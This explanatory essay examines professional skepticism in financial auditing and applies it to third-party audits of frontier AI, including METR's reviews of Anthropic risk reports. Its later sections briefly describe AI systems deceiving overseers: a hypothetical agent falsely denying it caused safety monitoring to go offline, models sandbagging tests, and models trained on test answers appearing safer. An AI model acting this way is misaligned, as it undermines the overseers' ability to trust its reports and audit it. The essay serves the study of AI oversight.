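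Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the study, found the same penalty, and tried unsuccessfully to reduce it. The group's research also found no reward for costly skepticism even when the auditor had explained the extra hours in the budget file, or when the company's audit committee was likely to protect the team from the consequences.

Rewarding auditors for skepticism can backfire. In the working paper *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer gave 112 senior auditors a case in which they had just carried out an appropriate but fruitless check for a new supervisor. Half received a positive evaluation for it, and half a middling one. The auditors then examined a company whose sales were growing despite a minor, moderate or severe fall in nonfinancial measures, such as its number of customers, and decided whether sales needed more investigation.

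The rewarded auditors saw their good evaluation as luck that was unlikely to recur. This made them less willing to investigate, which the researchers compare to quitting while ahead. As the fall became more severe, these auditors recognized that it contradicted the sales figures, but they were no more likely to act. They were also less willing to tell their manager about a severe discrepancy. A questionnaire about skeptical thinking would miss this failure, since the auditors' judgment was sound.

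Auditors whose real supervisors had rewarded costly skepticism were more motivated to be skeptical, but this did not cancel the effect of the unexpected reward. A dependable policy of rewarding skepticism could therefore help, though an occasional bonus may do little good. *Encouraging Skepticism in Auditors* (Shipman, 2021) says the published version of the research, which reports three experiments, reaches a similar conclusion. NC State describes related research in which supervisors were more likely to reward appropriate skepticism if their own had been rewarded, or if they were good at suspending judgment, a trait on the Hurtt scale.

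### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

A firm can change how it rates its staff, but it still depends on the auditee for its fee. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when that fee arrangement also changes. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors invented their readings.

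The researchers randomly placed about half of the 473 factories in the sample in a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 under the old system. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, or back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were close to the back-check readings.

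Late in the second year, the colleges made back-checks under both systems. The results for airborne particles show how auditors had been cheating. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where a false reading would make a factory look compliant without making it look suspiciously clean.

| System | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
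| Random assignment and central payment | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones. The regulator had already punished serious violators, sometimes by cutting off their electricity or water, so factories had reason to fear an honest report.

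Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one. Since their personalities were the same under both systems, this is good evidence that incentives affect what auditors report, whatever their lasting traits.

It is less clear which incentive mattered. The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, who paid them and how much, and how they were monitored, all together, and later added the accuracy bonus. Duflo and her colleagues have some nonexperimental evidence that the bonus helped, but they cannot separate the effects of the other changes. They also suspect that the changes depend on one another to work. For example, a factory could bribe an auditor whom nobody checks, and an auditor who depends on factories for future work would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

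Financial regulators could copy only some of this. Someone can recheck a bank balance, just as they can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but no instrument can measure goodwill.

### The hindsight objection

Investigators who accuse an auditor of lacking skepticism usually already know that the accounts were false. Warning signs are easy to pick out once the fraud is public, but the auditor saw them among hundreds of harmless oddities. Brazel's experiments strengthen this concern about hindsight, because they show that experienced auditors judge identical work by its result. A regulator may likewise blame an auditor for skipping a check that would have seemed a waste of time if the company had been honest.

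The label "weak skepticism" can also explain too little about why an audit failed. PCAOB staff acknowledge in the 2012 alert that poor audit work may have other causes, and they describe weak skepticism as "at least a contributing factor" in their examples. Someone who reads only the audit file often cannot tell whether the auditor was credulous, overworked or badly trained. The 60% figure from SEC cases therefore measures how often the regulator used the label, which may differ from how often weak skepticism caused the failure.

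Christian Orth, a partner at EY Germany, made a similar argument when he told the German parliament's inquiry that criminals at Wirecard had "managed to deceive everyone", according to The National's *EY partner says firm fell victim to criminals at Wirecard*. In 2019 an Indian tribunal overturned a two-year ban on the Price Waterhouse firms over Satyam because it found no direct evidence that they had taken part in the fraud. But it found them negligent on some counts and upheld an order to give up their audit fees, as Thakur (2019) explains in *Ruling of SAT in Price Waterhouse / Satyam Case*.

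It is fair to judge auditors only by what they knew and what the rules required at the time. Satyam's auditors clearly fail that test. They had received contradictory letters from the banks, a colleague had warned them, and the standards already told them to control the confirmations. Andersen's partners discussed their worries about Enron months before it collapsed. Wirecard is harder to judge, because a corrected letter from a trustee may have looked like routine paperwork in 2016, and the account of that exchange comes partly from a man on trial for the fraud. But EY did not need to suspect anyone to ask a bank about such a large balance.

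The objection also applies less to inspections than to enforcement cases, because inspectors can fault an audit even when no fraud has come to light. It hardly applies to Duflo's back-checks, because the colleges repeated a random selection of readings.

The objection is therefore stronger against claims about an auditor's state of mind than against findings that the auditor omitted a step. If an auditor did not write to the bank, for example, that criticism would have been fair even on the day the auditor signed.

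### What the public expects

Many people assume that a clean audit opinion means there is no fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Accountants call this difference the expectations gap.

The Indian tribunal sided with the auditors on this point. According to Thakur, the tribunal described an auditor as a watchdog, not a bloodhound, and said that aggressively hunting for fraud is the job of forensic auditors. It added that limits on time and cost prevent an audit from uncovering every fraud, especially a sophisticated one by senior managers.

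In 1993 Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher, divided the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors do into three parts: expectations that no audit could reasonably meet, duties that standards could reasonably impose but do not, and existing duties that auditors fail to perform. Better public information can help only with the first. A rule requiring auditors to test important documents for forgery, even when nothing looks wrong, would address the second, but audits would take longer and cost more.

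Satyam belongs mostly to the third. Even Satyam investors who did not believe that auditors catch every fraud could expect them to write to the banks directly.

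## Applying the norm to third-party audits of AI

At least one law that covers AI systems explicitly requires professional skepticism. Some proposals for auditing AI call for similar conduct without using the term.

### Where the norm already appears

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) governs the yearly audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms and search engines. It draws heavily on financial auditing. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance and are expected to use "professional judgment and scepticism", which involves examining evidence critically and considering what the platform may have misstated.

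That explanation comes from the regulation's introductory recitals, but two binding articles also name skepticism. Article 11 requires evidence that the auditor, exercising skepticism, judges to be reliable. Article 10 requires auditors to adapt their methods and run tests, including tests of algorithms where relevant, if skepticism gives them reasonable doubts about what the platform has told them. The regulation also treats errors in a platform-supplied test environment as misstatements, just like errors in a document.

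The audits can cover any chat functions and recommender systems built on language models that a platform deploys. Auditors have a right to access the data, staff, premises and testing environments they need. However, the platform chooses its own auditor, and the auditor's criteria start from the benchmarks the platform uses to check its own compliance. An auditor with reservations about a benchmark can comment on it and still reach a positive conclusion.

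Outside this law, descriptions of skeptical conduct are easier to find than the term "professional skepticism." *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) makes verification of evidence a separate step of the audit, so the auditor does more than read what the company submitted. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out plans for a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics for the field.

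Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go into much more detail in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose that third parties use non-public information to check leading AI developers' safety and security claims and practices. They cite the PCAOB's AS 1000 as a model for setting general goals. Much of their proposal concerns how far an auditor should trust a company, but they do not use the term "professional skepticism". They mention "healthy skepticism" only as a benefit of bringing in outsiders, who can guard against groupthink.

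All of this is separate from the question of how skeptical accountants should be of the AI tools they use in their own audits.

### Four levels of trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The auditor takes less on trust at each successive level.

| Level | Length | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
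|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Most of the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2 | Months | That samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
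| AAL-4 | Continuous | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose guesses, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

Suppose a company has a rule against releasing a model until it passes certain safety tests, and claims it followed the rule for its latest release. At AAL-1, the auditor would read the rule and the company's account of the decision, interview a few key people, and spend some weeks testing the model. This could expose an obvious contradiction, but the auditor would largely have to take the company's word that its staff ran the required tests before the release and reported the results accurately.

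An AAL-2 auditor would examine the release checklist and the records of who decided what, interview staff in several departments, and rerun a sample of the company's tests. The auditor would also check that the tested model was the one customers were using. One example of an AAL-2 finding from Brundage and colleagues is confirmation that a company followed its release rule. The audit could catch carelessness or cherry-picked results, though sophisticated forgery might still defeat it.

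At AAL-3, the auditor would follow the release decision as it happened, with access to internal messages about safety. The auditor could also compare the company's use of computing power with its declared training runs to look for undisclosed models. These checks would depend on the monitoring equipment, which an AAL-4 audit would also test. AAL-4 auditors would use tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, and several teams would work independently of one another.

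Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-2 with the reasonable assurance of a financial audit. That is generous, at least on honesty, because a financial auditor taking the neutral view cannot assume honesty, while an AAL-2 auditor assumes that nobody is actively lying. AAL-1 is further from the norm, because the auditor treats management representations as close to proof. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards. AAL-4, by contrast, resembles presumptive doubt, since its conclusions should hold even if the company takes every opportunity to cheat.

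There is still a reasonable case for the lower levels. Financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, and an auditor who openly assumes good faith at least does not promise to find such fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

The date they gave for AAL-2 has now passed. Participation in outside assessments has grown. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot examined risks from AI agents that these companies use internally, which an audit of a single public product would miss. But outside review remains largely voluntary. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term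 Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, had the power to request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

### METR's review of a staff survey

Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe, and it gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

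A third review shows more clearly what a skeptical outsider can add. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even an entry-level researcher at the company, and it treated AI research, the field it knew best, as an early indicator for other fields. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

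METR received the survey questions, details of Anthropic's follow-up on the answers, an internal review of the report, and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. It then compared this material with the published claims.

Anthropic had written that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but five had initially given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question as Anthropic had meant it, but Anthropic still counted that person as a "no". METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review, then dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

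METR's larger objection was to the survey itself. Respondents had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer they could choose was that this was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even 16 honest responses could not have shown that the risk was very low.

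Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. The revised ISA 240 forbids auditors to favor corroborating evidence in this way, but in this case the evidence was already biased before the reviewer became involved.

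METR also questioned the reasoning. It argued that ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger, because AI could greatly accelerate research while humans still chose its direction. It also said Anthropic had not explained why AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

METR had to take some things on trust. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It did not look deeply into whether AI research was a good indicator for other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity. It also did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave some non-public evidence out of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it made no redactions. METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future reviews.

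METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. This position is close to what auditing standards require, since an auditor who believes management is right still needs persuasive evidence. METR based its agreement largely on evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests and the months Opus 4.6 had been in public use without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use is useful, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and it doesn't exist for a model that stays inside the company.

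### Evidence without a bank

In the earlier probability example, one document from an independent bank provided as much evidence as many documents from management. AI auditors often have no comparable independent source. If a developer claims that its staff ran a safety test in March, probably nobody outside the company has a record of it.

The best substitute is usually a test the auditor runs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure environments where the developer cannot watch or influence the tests. They also want developers to promise not to train models on the test questions, since a model that had learned the answers would look safer than it was.

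A test is still weaker evidence than a bank's letter. The bank can confirm the whole balance, but the worst behavior seen in a test is only a lower bound on the worst that could happen. An auditor who finds a dangerous ability knows the system has it, but one who finds none may have run out of time. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and sometimes get only days.

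The AI being audited can also produce misleading evidence. Suppose a developer finds that its safety monitoring was off for an hour and asks the AI agent working on the system at the time whether it was responsible. The agent wrongly says it was not.

Financial auditing has no good category for that denial. It is not a management representation, because no manager made it, and it is not independent evidence. A company could pass it on to an auditor in good faith, so AAL-2's assumption that the company is not lying offers no protection. An auditor would need records that the agent could not alter. The auditor can decide not to rely on the agent's account without settling whether the agent intended to deceive anyone.

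A model may also perform below its ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues propose that AAL-2 auditors investigate this partly by examining the model's internal workings. In January 2026, they thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could carry out very sophisticated schemes to undermine an audit. They expected auditors to eventually need stronger techniques against deception by people or machines.

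### Missing criteria and moving targets

Financial auditors compare accounts with detailed accounting rules, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria that are as detailed. An AI auditor can check whether a company followed its release rule, but has much less basis for judging whether the rule was strict enough. If audits covered only a company's own promises, a company could pass most easily by promising very little.

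They therefore want auditors to also draw on laws, industry practice and criteria written by experts. This would help, but a company can more easily dispute a standard that its auditor partly chose. METR's review suggested that future surveys offer an answer such as "less than 1%", but it too had no agreed rule for how low a "very low" risk of catastrophe must be.

Annual accounts describe a period that has ended, but a developer can change an AI model's instructions, filters or access to tools the day after an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. METR's review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it already did not apply to Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview.

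One proposal is to attach conditions to each audit conclusion and let the conclusion lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors might review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine each major release separately, and use automated monitoring for behavior that can change at any time. Someone would still have to decide which changes matter. Financial auditors have thresholds for material misstatements, but AI auditors have not yet agreed on how large a change in a system should trigger a new audit.

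### Access, payment and oversight

Auditors of frontier AI mostly depend on the developer's permission for access, whereas auditors of online platforms in the EU have a legal right to information. An auditor who wants access to the developer's next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one. Arthur Andersen had a similar reason to please Enron, although its main concern was fees.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite international and US auditing standards as precedents, but the usual response in financial auditing is milder. Auditors who cannot get enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one, rather than concluding that the accounts are false. The milder response also seems fairer for AI, because a developer may have legitimate security reasons to protect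 a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves. Either response is useful only if the company cannot stop the auditor from publishing it.

Another problem is who pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues discuss insurers, a regulator-run fund, and an industry levy. They call for progress by the end of 2026 but do not choose among the options, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies such as the experiment with Indian factories. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the auditee to pay. They also note that other fields often consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. AI auditors may struggle to stay below that share because there are so few frontier developers.

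Changing who pays would not solve the access problem. An auditor paid from a levy would still need the developer's permission to see its systems, unless the law or a binding contract guaranteed access.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB. It could inspect auditors and revoke their accreditation, and governments would give final approval to its standards. To limit industry influence, many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing. Qualified inspectors could be hard to find. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI.

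One inspection method they suggest is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This resembles the back-checks in India, which worked because engineers could return to the same chimneys. For AI, the developer would have to preserve the audited version of the system. Otherwise the second auditor might get a different result simply because the system had changed.
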